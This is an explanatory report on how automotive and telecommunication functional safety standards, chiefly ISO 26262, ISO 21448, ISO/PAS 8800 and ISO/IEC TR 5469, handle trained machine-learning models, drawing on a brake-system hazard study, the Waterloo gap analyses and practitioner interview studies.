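# Safety standards for machine learning in vehicles and telecommunication networks, and what they leave out

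## What functional safety standards ask for, and why trained models fit them badly

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly or failing in a safe way. Antilock brakes, railway signals and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors all need it. Engineers in these industries follow functional safety standards, which set out which dangers to analyse, which protections to build in and which tests to run. These standards were designed for hardware that breaks and software that people specify and then write. In machine learning (ML), a computer works out the software's behaviour from examples, so the people responsible for the product cannot point to the line of code where they decided that behaviour.

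In this field, harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how bad it is. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in its setting. That level differs between commercial and military use of the same aircraft.

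The general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies across industries and grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 for the least critical to 4 for the most. Several industries have since written their own versions. The version for road vehicles is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The introduction to *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes it as an adaptation of IEC 61508.

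### Where harm comes from

Some harm starts with a random hardware fault, such as a short circuit inside a wheel speed sensor. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate.

A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design or code that causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) gives an example in which the brake software receives no fresh wheel speed reading and may keep repeating its last command, even if that command was to release pressure. A second copy of the software would not help, because it would contain the same mistake.

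A functional insufficiency is a limit in the specification or performance of a function that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera with no fault may still be unable to make out a distant pedestrian in fog.

ISO 26262 covers random and systematic faults. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from the malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems, and its scope excludes their "nominal performance", or how well they do their job when they work as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with functional insufficiencies. The exclusion will probably remain in the third edition of ISO 26262, now in preparation, since the working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* has the same sentence in its scope. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives the second quarter of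 2028 as the expected publication date.

### One braking function, from hazard to test

Becker and colleagues applied the early steps of ISO 26262 to an ordinary hydraulic brake system with antilock, traction and stability control, in a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They used the first edition (2011), but the 2018 edition keeps the same sequence: define the system, analyse its hazards and grade their risks, then derive safety requirements.

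The definition specifies what belongs to the system. Here it included the control module, the valves that set brake pressure, and the sensors, but not steering or engine control.

The analysts asked what would happen if each function or command came too late, too strongly, at the wrong moment or not at all. They identified 159 unsafe control actions and nine hazards for the whole vehicle. One hazard was insufficient deceleration, in which the car slows less than the driver or another system has commanded. This can happen, for instance, when adaptive cruise control requests braking and the control module does not raise the brake pressure.

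Each hazard then needs a grade, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict the development of a part must be. The analysts wrote out 201 driving situations and rated the hazards in them on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability);
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

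ISO 26262 has a table for turning the ratings into a grade. When all three classes are 1 or higher, the table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM (quality management), for which ISO 26262 requires no special measures. For example, a driver might brake hard in heavy traffic at between 40 and 100 km/h and lose control of the car's speed. A crash could kill (S3), the situation is common (E4) and the driver can do little about it (C3), so the sum is 10 and the grade is D.

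A deadly hazard can still receive a low grade. For a car that swerves unexpectedly during an evasive manoeuvre, the analysts again rated severity S3 and controllability C3, but the grade was ASIL B because such manoeuvres are uncommon (E2). The standard requires each hazard to take its worst grade across all situations. The ratings also involve judgement. For unintended acceleration, one analyst chose C2 and another C3 for the same situation, and they never agreed. That difference can change the grade by a whole letter.

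Engineers derive a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle, from the graded hazard. Becker and colleagues merged insufficient deceleration with loss of speed control and set an ASIL D goal of preventing insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions. A car violates the goal if it exceeds the legal stopping distance, or if its deceleration falls short of the commanded level by more than a certain margin. They left the margin "to be determined" because a manufacturer would have to choose it for a particular car.

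The next job is to ask what could violate the goals, and to write a requirement against it. Two safety analyses produced 195 potential faults and 722 causal factors, and from these the study derived 198 functional safety requirements, 91 of them for the control module. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal that it serves. Some examples for the control module under the braking goal:

- The system has to check the antilock function periodically, often enough to catch a fault before it can lead to a dangerous event.
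- Where the design has two redundant elements, a power failure in one must not affect the other.
- The module must not issue electronic braking commands until it has checked its communication channels at start-up.

If the system detects a fault, it has to move to a safe state in time and warn the driver. For a serious fault in the control module, the safe state might be one in which all the electronic features are off and the driver brakes mechanically.

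Designers would then choose hardware and write code for each requirement. The study left that stage to manufacturers but did propose tests. In the test for the braking goal, the driver brakes hard at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic while testers short-circuit a wheel speed sensor, swap the left and right sensors, or send a false command that opens the pressure release valves. The car passes if it detects the fault, still brakes adequately, enters the right safe state and alerts the driver.

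Each of these simulated faults is labeled with the number of a causal factor. The short circuit in the sensor, for example, is number 34. An assessor can trace that test to its causal factor, then through the unsafe command and the hazard to the safety goal. Engineers often draw the process as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. Much of the confidence in the finished product comes from the links between the two sides.

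### How people make a trained model

Cars use ML mainly for perception, which means turning signals from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of what is around the vehicle. Developers usually build a pedestrian detector, for example, by supervised learning, where the model learns from examples labeled with the right answers.

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe the work in stages. It begins with data. People collect images, and annotators draw a box around each object and give it a label such as "pedestrian". Where real images would be too costly or dangerous to obtain, developers add artificial ones. They also divide the data by purpose. The model learns from the training data. Validation data serve for frequent checks during training, so that developers can adjust the settings of the training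 procedure. Verification data, which most ML papers call test data, stay apart from development and show how the chosen model performs on inputs it has not met before. (In ordinary software engineering "validation" has another meaning, namely an independent check that the product meets its users' needs. The two professions regularly confuse each other with it.)

The model itself is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, the weights. Before training, the developers choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers lie from the labels. In its simplest form it is an average over the *N* training examples:

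$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_w(x_i)$ the model's answer with weights $w$, and $\ell$ the penalty for the difference between answer and label. The training program changes the weights a little at a time to reduce $L$. If the model does not perform well enough on the validation data, the developers change the settings or collect more images.

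Mobile operators use the same technique on other kinds of data. In load balancing, a model predicts which radio cells will become crowded, so that the network can move some phones to a neighbouring cell in advance. Models also forecast quiet periods, when the operator can switch equipment off to save energy. In channel prediction, which works on a much shorter timescale, a model estimates how the radio path between antenna and phone is about to change, and the base station adjusts its signal to suit. A wrong prediction usually slows a connection or drops a call. This matters more when the call is an emergency one, and the National Academies list emergency call systems as safety-critical.

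### Where the chain breaks

The brake module must not issue electronic commands until it has checked its channels. A programmer can write this requirement as a condition in the code. A reviewer can read that condition, and a tester can disconnect a channel and see whether the module still issues commands.

Now suppose the requirement is that the car must detect any pedestrian within its stopping distance. Developers can't write this as a condition in code, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Instead, they write a training program that sets the model's numerical weights. Nobody writes the rule that the model applies, so a reviewer who opens the model file finds only the weights.

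The data replace the missing rule by encoding the requirements that developers want the model to meet, as Ashmore and colleagues point out. The National Academies agree and add that such a specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar reading. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between their labels. This smoothness assumption is hard to justify for some ML methods.

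The gaps can be unexpected. One system trained to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A code review would not have found this, and a test would have found it only if someone had thought to include a bear on grass. Wrong or missing labels also cause problems, as do rare cases, for which the formula above shows the reason. If ten images in a hundred thousand show a person in a wheelchair, a model that gets all ten wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate, so training does little to correct the mistakes.

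Ordinary software also has incomplete specifications. In the braking study, 77 of the 722 causal factors concerned a wrong or incomplete process model or calibration. But an engineer who suspects that written code is missing a case can read the code to check, then repair that one case. With a trained model, the engineer has to find an input that the model gets wrong, and the usual repair is to retrain it with more data, which may change its answers to other inputs. Mathematical proof offers limited help so far. According to the National Academies, methods that certify a network against small changes to an image cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

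Fault injection is only partly useful for testing systems that rely on trained models. Testers can still short-circuit the camera or cut its power, but they cannot use fault injection to make a working detector overlook somebody in an unusual coat, because no fault causes that error.

Developers can narrow the problem by limiting where the function may operate. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a driving function is meant to work. For example, a function might be designed only for freeways in daylight and good weather. The ODD determines what the training data have to cover, and the function will perform worse in any part of the ODD that the data miss. A model trained on clear photographs of stop signs will have trouble recognizing the same signs in harsh conditions. The car also needs a way to detect when it has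 left its ODD. If it uses another trained model to detect fog, that model will also make mistakes.

The upper part of the ISO 26262 procedure still applies to trained models. The hazard analysis, the ASIL and the safety goal stay the same, because a missed pedestrian is equally dangerous whether a person or a training program produced the detector. The procedure fits badly at the next level down, where a requirement on the component should lead to a design that somebody can inspect.

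### Standards, specifications and reports

Several documents are now meant to repair the chain, but they differ in authority. The joint drafting rules of ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2021) distinguish the main types of document.

An International Standard is the full product of the consensus process. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is not yet ready for an International Standard but may be later, perhaps because the technology is still developing or support is lacking. It may contain requirements. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS), such as ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, responds to an urgent market need and represents agreement within a working group or an outside organisation. After at most six years, a PAS must become an International Standard or be withdrawn. A Technical Report (TR) only informs, and may not contain requirements, recommendations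 or permissions. A company whose engineers have closely followed ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on functional safety and AI systems, therefore still cannot meaningfully claim conformity with it.

The verb in a standard's provision shows whether the provision is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement, and a company that departs from it can no longer claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the committee thinks is particularly suitable but which does not rule out other courses. "May" gives permission. Under the provision "the developer should analyse the dataset", a developer can skip the analysis and still conform.

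The mobile industry has similar conventions. Its specifications come from 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies. A drafting note in 3GPP's *TR 21.802* (2025) reserves "shall" for mandatory requirements and keeps it out of Technical Reports. The term "Technical Specification" can mislead readers from the car industry, because at 3GPP it refers to the normal finished product and does not signal that agreement is still missing.

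Even a requirement worded with "shall" binds only those who choose to claim conformity. ISO/IEC state that a document does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, although a law or contract that refers to it can. For example, a carmaker that writes ISO 26262 into its purchasing contracts makes the standard compulsory for its brake supplier, whether or not a regulator requires it.

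## What ISO 26262 leaves unsaid about machine learning

A supplier whose contract names ISO 26262 must apply it to all the safety-related software it delivers, including any trained model. Most of the difficulty with trained models comes from Part 6, which covers software development. It requires engineers to use methods from a series of tables that grade each method at each ASIL. Two plus signs mean the method is highly recommended, one means it is recommended, and an "o" means there is no recommendation for or against it. In the table on error handling, for example, graceful degradation (protecting the most important functions at the expense of the others) has two plus signs at ASIL C and D, while running independent versions of the software in parallel has one at C and two at D.

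### How much of the software part still applies

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) of the University of Waterloo went through these tables to see which methods still make sense for a trained model. They counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of the first edition, 34 of them for software units, the smallest pieces that a team develops separately. They assumed that programmers still write the overall architecture and that ML appears only inside single units. They then sorted the 34 techniques into those that apply unchanged, those that need adapting and those that do not apply.

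Methods that treat the unit as a closed box mostly carry over. A tester can feed extreme values to a neural network just as well as to a written program. Some methods that work on the unit's internals also carry over, since a tester can inject faults by breaking links in the network or changing its weights at random. A walk-through, where colleagues follow the logic of the code step by step, would need adapting because the network has no readable logic. About 40% of the techniques had no counterpart at all. For instance, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes doesn't apply to a file of weights. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did carry over belonged to the lower ASILs, so they help least at the highest levels of risk.

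A plain count treats a naming rule and a code inspection as equal losses. The follow-up report weighted the methods instead. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed every requirement in Part 6 and listed 83 methods. (Without its eight topics for coding guidelines, the total would be the earlier 75.) They traced the conflict to two obstacles: nobody can completely specify what the model should do, and nobody can read how it does it. For each obstacle they calculated what share of the methods remains usable at a given ASIL *a*:

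$$\text{score}_a = \frac{\sum_{i \in U} w_{i,a}}{\sum_{i \in T} w_{i,a}}$$

Here $T$ is the total set of methods, $U$ contains only those that still work, and the weight $w_{i,a}$ is 1 if the standard recommends method $i$ at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. If a set held one highly recommended and two recommended methods, and only the highly recommended one still worked, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

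| Condition | Verification methods, such as inspection | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification exists, but people cannot read the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

An unreadable implementation hardly affects testing, because a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs, but it rules out three quarters of the verification methods. A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both problems, and the table has no row for that case. The scores in such a row could be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing, since a method would have to remain usable under both conditions.

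These figures depend on the authors' yes-or-no judgements, and other engineers might judge differently. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for automotive ML, listed code inspection and structural coverage (how much of the code the tests have run) among the practices that would need special treatment, and concluded that some requirements cannot apply to ML units. Salay and Czarnecki thought that another measure could serve the purpose of structural coverage, such as the number of a network's neurons that the tests activate.

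They also found a problem that changing methods cannot solve. Part 6 requires unit tests to show that the software meets its specification, and they read this as making every failed test serious at every ASIL. The standard accepts a very low failure rate for hardware because nobody can eliminate random faults. Programmers can, at least in principle, correct every software error that a test reveals, but a trained model normally gets some of its test examples wrong even after retraining.

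### What the Waterloo researchers proposed

Salay and colleagues had five recommendations for the ISO 26262 committee in 2017:

- **Hazards.** The definition should include harm that arises from the way people behave around automation, even when nothing malfunctions. A driver may stop watching the steering because the assistance seems cleverer than it is. (ISO 21448 has since taken up foreseeable misuse.)
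- **Faults.** Developers should have to use tools that look for faults peculiar to ML, such as bad training data.
- **Training data.** If engineers can fully specify a function, the standard can require them to program it. Otherwise it should relax the demand for a complete specification and require a specification of the training set, with measures of its coverage. At high ASILs the researchers doubted that better data alone would ever bring errors down far enough, so they also wanted protection such as redundant detectors trained on different data.
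- **Architecture.** The standard should not encourage end-to-end learning, where a single network turns camera images straight into steering commands. An assessor cannot divide such a system into stable units and examine them one by one.
- **Methods.** The standard should state the purpose of a method and leave the details open. The rule about variable names exists to make code clear, so the standard could ask for any accepted way of increasing clarity.

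The 2018 report turned much of this into draft text, with twelve new requirements and three amended ones. One new requirement makes developers ask at the outset whether they need ML. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it with lidar or radar, but they can't do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". If the car only has to avoid hitting things, the obstacle requirement also covers pedestrians, and the team should write a program. The car needs a trained model if it has to know which object is the pedestrian, for example when it can no longer avoid hitting one of two objects.

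When a team does need ML, it would write requirements for the data, along with the strongest partial specification it can find, such as that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. A program can check this while the car is driving, and a detector that reports a 10-foot pedestrian has clearly made a mistake.

The draft requirements are weakest for the most serious error, missing a pedestrian. The height rule catches only false alarms. To catch a miss, the program needs a rule for when an object must be a pedestrian, such as when it is a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. But Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that nobody can define a leg in pixels any more than a pedestrian. They suggest describing the body with a model of connected parts, which people can understand but which still has to learn partly from examples.

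Both analyses cover the older 2011 edition, and a count of the 2018 edition might come out differently. However, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the many-layered models that most perception systems use. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published at the end of 2024, has its own gap analysis of ISO 26262 in Annex C.

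### Proposals to extend the standard

One way to fill the gap is to fit ML work into ISO 26262's existing phases. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) proposed starting to design the ML solution in the concept phase (Part 3), defining its algorithms and interfaces under Part 6, and monitoring the released product under Part 7.

A more recent proposal, *A Systematic Approach to Enhancing ISO 26262 with Machine Learning-Specific Life Cycle* (Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke, 2024), adds three phases for preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Iyenghar explains in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter, *Safety Systems* (2025), that the trained model is often only a prototype, which developers then adapt to the car's hardware and connect to other software. The model therefore needs another round of tests before release, which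 a single "software unit" phase would not make obvious.

Each phase has defined inputs, outputs and desired properties, including completeness, consistency, robustness and the ability to handle uncertainty. The team collected test methods from a technical report on testing AI systems (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11) and a draft of ISO/PAS 8800, and matched them to the phases and properties. Following an annex of IEC 61508, they gave each method a rigour level, R1 or R2, based on how effectively it establishes the property.

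Gracic and Pawelke work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system should achieve an ASIL. It proposes grading test methods, with more effective methods earning a higher grade. This grading is the main advance on the Waterloo work, because it connects ML tests to an ASIL. Development teams at Volkswagen already use it, and one developer there said it had helped his team find and document "white spots" in the data selected for a model.

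CARIAD gives no figures for the effect on safety, and an employer's web page is weak evidence that its own method works. The proposal also goes only up to ASIL B and leaves higher grades to future work, so it could not support a model with an ASIL D requirement, such as the braking goal in the study by Becker and colleagues. The team chose the properties and test methods by expert judgement, so another group of experts could reasonably produce different tables.

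### What ten practitioners said

Reading a standard shows what it omits, but not whether the omissions cause problems in practice. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) asked people who build safety-critical systems with ML about such problems in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs, outputs or inner state while the model operates and can trigger a safe reaction.

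The researchers, from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited from five companies: a carmaker, a developer of automated driving, a maker of industrial cameras, a firm that optimises deep learning for connected devices, and a builder of telecommunication networks. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academics who had worked with ML in industry.

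The analysis had two cycles of coding, which means labelling interview passages by topic. In the first, the two interviewers independently marked the passages relevant to their questions. They found 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors, which they grouped into preliminary themes. Thirteen researchers from industry and academia then discussed the themes in a workshop. In the second cycle, two other team members matched the statements to the revised themes, so that the interviewers would not simply confirm their own ideas. This produced 17 challenges in six groups.

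| Group | Challenges | What it makes harder to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of insight into the model's decisions | No access to inner states; no failure models; protection of intellectual property | Monitors |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | Unclear metrics or limits; unclear measure of confidence | Monitors |
| Missing guidelines for selecting data | Selection disconnected from requirements; ingrained habits; no criterion for completeness; no measure of variety | Training data and monitors |
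| Overhead of monitoring | Limited computing resources; timing; fewer correct detections | Monitors |
| Unclear design domain | Domain depends on the available data; uncertain context | Training data |
| Unsuitable safety standards | Focus on process; no guidance on probabilistic effects in software; safety case only through the monitor | Training data and monitors |

Five of the ten interviewees said that the safety standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for developing ML models. Heyn and colleagues do not report what the other five thought.

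#### Process instead of technical solutions

An engineer who integrates ML models said that ISO 26262 specifies how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable and how to achieve that, but takes a "completely process oriented approach" to software. A company can therefore plan, review and document its data collection properly and still not know what to collect. One developer had a requirement to gather data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. A requirements engineer complained that ISO 26262 does not cover how to tell whether the data are representative.

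*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the truck developer Torc, repeats the interviewees' complaint that standards mention the need to make ML safe but don't prescribe specific techniques for doing so. Torc was introducing a technique of its own, so it had a reason to stress the gap. There is also a case for leaving specific techniques out of standards. Salay and colleagues wanted requirements to describe the purpose of a method because ISO 26262 was tied to the details of one style of programming, and a standard that prescribed today's ML techniques could run into the same problem.

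#### No guidance on probabilistic error in software

The engineer's remark about faults per hour also points to the difficulty that Salay and Czarnecki found in ISO 26262. A hardware designer can estimate a component's failure rate and compare it with a target. A developer may know that a pedestrian detector misses one person in a thousand, but the standard gives no target for that miss rate. The developer therefore cannot tell from the standard whether to retrain the model, add a second sensor or release the product.

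ISO/PAS 8800 does not fully solve this problem. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. The paper says these two standards do not provide such a breakdown for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under some conditions while the driver stands by to take over. If that is correct, the acceptable error rate is still missing, but from an earlier stage of the work. The proposal from Iyenghar and colleagues does not set one either, since it only grades test methods by their effectiveness.

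#### A safety case that rests on the monitor

A safety case, or assurance argument, is a structured argument linking the claim that a system is safe enough to the evidence for it. A team that cannot make that argument for the model can still satisfy the standard by grading the model QM and assigning the whole ASIL to a conventionally programmed monitor. One developer objected that safety has then "moved from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both.

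The functional safety manager pointed out that, under this arrangement, engineers must ensure freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in the QM model cannot corrupt the monitor, for instance by overwriting its memory. Monitors also use some of the car's limited computing power and may reject some of the model's correct detections.

But relying on the monitor is sometimes justified. Salay and Czarnecki recommend a similar design, the safety envelope, when engineers can replace the original safety requirement with a stricter one they can fully specify. A programmed component then keeps the car away from every object, whatever it is, and the model only improves the driving within that limit. The developer's objection is strongest where no such replacement exists. If safety depends on recognising a pedestrian, writing a simple monitor to do so presents the same difficulty that led programmers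 to use ML.

### The study's four recommendations

Heyn and colleagues looked for causes behind the 17 challenges and based their recommendations on what they found. Companies can follow most of these recommendations without waiting for a new standard.

One recommendation is that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property. An interviewee who works on automated driving called their model a black box and said this was partly the supplier's decision: "they don't want to tell us". Such contract terms can be as much of an obstacle as the model's mathematics, because a carmaker without access to the inside of the model cannot work out how it might fail or what a monitor should look for.

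Companies should also check how well a model's confidence scores match its accuracy. Many models attach a score to each answer, and a monitor may reject answers with low scores. If only six in ten answers with scores of 0.9 or above are right, a monitor that accepts them all will let many errors through.

The third piece of advice concerns data selection, which several companies based on habits that nobody had properly documented. A systematic process would let an assessor trace a system requirement to the data collected for it. It might also save money, because teams that know what data they need can collect less.

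Finally, the researchers recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and its monitor, partly because the hardware in cars is limited. The monitor could then be smaller and faster and would overrule the model less often. But the model would have safety requirements of its own, and these lead to requirements on the training data. A company that follows this advice needs the guidance that the interviewees could not find in ISO 26262.

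### How well the findings hold up

Ten interviews are enough to show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. Contacts at the companies proposed the candidates, and three interviewees also took part in the workshop that checked the themes. The published quotations come from only six of the ten people, and nearly half of the quotations in the results section come from one interview about automated driving.

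The study provides no basis for claims about telecommunication network standards. One of the five companies builds networks, but every published remark about standards concerns ISO 26262 or its grades. The later journal version, *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), describes the ten interviewees as practitioners in the automotive industry.

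The journal version keeps the 17 challenges and six groups and links them to decisions about the system's architecture, such as where to place the data pipeline and the monitors. It also adds a survey in which six requirements engineering specialists rated the recommendations. All six agreed with relating confidence to performance, and all agreed that engineers need methods for applying safety standards to the selection of training data. Four favoured the advice on intellectual property, one was neutral and one was against it. Three were neutral on sharing safety requirements between model and monitor.

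Both versions rest on interviews held before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, so the interviewees were not judging the document written to address their complaint. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of ML, but concludes that the existing standards together still do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

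Other interview studies offer some support, but *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) and *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) are not independent of each other. They analyse different themes from the same interviews, held with 19 people from five companies in 2021 and 2022.

The most useful check, *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), came after ISO/PAS 8800. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They too work in Gothenburg and drew largely on the Swedish car industry. They report 13 companies, but their list of interviewees names 11. They asked how changing requirements cause problems and did not ask people to rate particular standards, so their results bear only indirectly on the earlier complaints.

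Their interviewees said that when a team retrains a model or changes a sensor, the written requirements no longer match what the system does. Tests of the new behaviour pile up as the next update approaches. The risk analysis also goes out of date, and one engineer said that new tools and methods give different risk scores, so the team has to adapt its testing. Heyn and colleagues had found engineers who did not know what to write in a specification, and in 2025 engineers also struggled to keep a specification accurate once they had written it.

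Saeeda and Abraham also report a move towards end-to-end architectures, which Salay and colleagues asked the ISO 26262 committee not to encourage. Salay and colleagues assumed in their 2017 count that ML stays inside separate software units. In a car where one network handles most of the processing between camera and steering, engineers have hardly any separate units left on which to use the methods that still suit ML.

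## Choosing the standards for a vehicle function that uses machine learning

ISO 26262 applies to almost all safety-related electronics in a car, but it leaves so much about trained models unaddressed that engineers have to use other documents as well. Which ones they need depends on the function, and engineers can make most of the choice by answering four questions.

| Question | What a "yes" brings in |
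|---|---|
| Does the function carry a safety requirement? | ISO 26262, and ISO/PAS 8800 if the requirement reaches the model |
| Can it cause harm when nothing has broken? | ISO 21448 if the function depends on awareness of its surroundings; otherwise ISO/PAS 8800 alone |
| Is the model inside the safety function? | Safety requirements on the model itself, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps to classify |
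| Does the vehicle drive itself? | ISO/TS 5083 at automation levels 3 and 4; UL 4600 if no human supervises |

Two functions show how the answers can differ. One is an engine controller with a model that optimises its performance, an example from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). The other is a camera-based detector that reads speed limit signs.

### Does the function carry a safety requirement?

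The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle determine whether a function has a safety requirement. They do this through hazard analysis, which is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, and follow ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 or a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083. If their analysis gives the function an ASIL, ISO 26262 applies. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies if the model has to meet part of the safety requirement. A model that recommends music has no safety requirement, so the team needs no further safety standards for it as long as it cannot interfere with software that does have one.

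The engine controller probably carries one, since too much torque at the wrong moment would make the car accelerate unexpectedly. Whether the sign detector carries one depends on how the car uses its output. If the car only shows the limit on the dashboard, the driver can still read the sign, and the hazard may be graded QM. If the car sets its own speed from the detector's output, reading a 30 as an 80 could kill somebody.

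ISO/PAS 8800 applies to series production road vehicles other than mopeds. It excludes one-off systems in special vehicles, such as those designed for drivers with disabilities. For equipment outside the car, such as a roadside camera that detects objects for the car, it covers the effect on the car's safety but not the equipment's development. The equipment's makers can still use the document as a reference if their own industry has nothing suitable.

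### Can it cause harm when nothing has broken?

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers applying it look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a functional insufficiency. Low sun behind a speed limit sign could be one. They classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. For the known hazardous scenarios, they improve the function or restrict its operational design domain (ODD). To find the unknown ones, they test the car in varied traffic and in simulation. They can release the function when they have evidence that the risk from both groups is acceptably low.

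The standard covers functions that can do harm without a fault, but only where safety depends on situational awareness that the car derives from sensors and algorithms. These functions include emergency intervention systems, such as automatic emergency braking, and driving automation at levels 1 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the car assists a driver who supervises it. At level 3, a driver still stands by. At level 4, the car needs no driver within its ODD, and at level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

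A sign detector that controls the car's speed is therefore within the scope of ISO 21448. The engine controller is not, because its function does not depend on detecting what is on the road. But its model could also go wrong without a fault, for instance by requesting too much torque at a combination of altitude and temperature missing from its training data. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the ideas of ISO 21448 to this kind of model.

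ISO 21448 itself discusses the implications for machine learning in Annex D.2. In March 2023, *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) listed this annex alongside the planned ISO/PAS 8800 and an annex of the planned ISO/TS 5083. The committee behind ISO/PAS 8800 has since harmonised the concepts in the two annexes and added guidance on safety requirements, safety analysis and evidence for ML.

### Is the model inside the safety function?

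The general technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), has two scales for this question. One of them, the usage level, describes AI's role in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make automated decisions about its function | A detector that triggers emergency braking |
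| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions | A model that diagnoses faulty sensors |
| B1 | Helps only with development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates control software |
| B2 | Helps only with development, for a function that cannot make such decisions | A tool that helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A driving model that works under a programmed emergency brake |
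| D | Stays outside, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A music recommender |

The guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C. It covers AI that performs a safety-related function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism for something else. It has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so a team whose programmers rely on an AI coding assistant needs guidance from another source.

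Monitoring a model with conventional software can change the model's level. If the engine model may set the torque freely, it belongs at A1. If a programmed monitor cuts the torque whenever it exceeds what the accelerator pedal justifies, the monitor carries the ASIL under ISO 26262 and the model drops to level C. This monitor is easy to specify because the pedal position gives it an independent reference. A monitor for the sign detector could compare each reading with the speed limit on a digital map, but the map may not include temporary signs at new roadworks. A detector that controls speed would therefore probably stay at A1.

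The technology class describes how far existing standards can support the argument for safety:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the technology the properties it needs.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify such methods either.

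For technology outside Class I, ISO/IEC suggest dividing the work into three stages: acquiring the data, deriving knowledge from it, and generating outputs. The team decides which properties matter at each stage and sets acceptance criteria for them.

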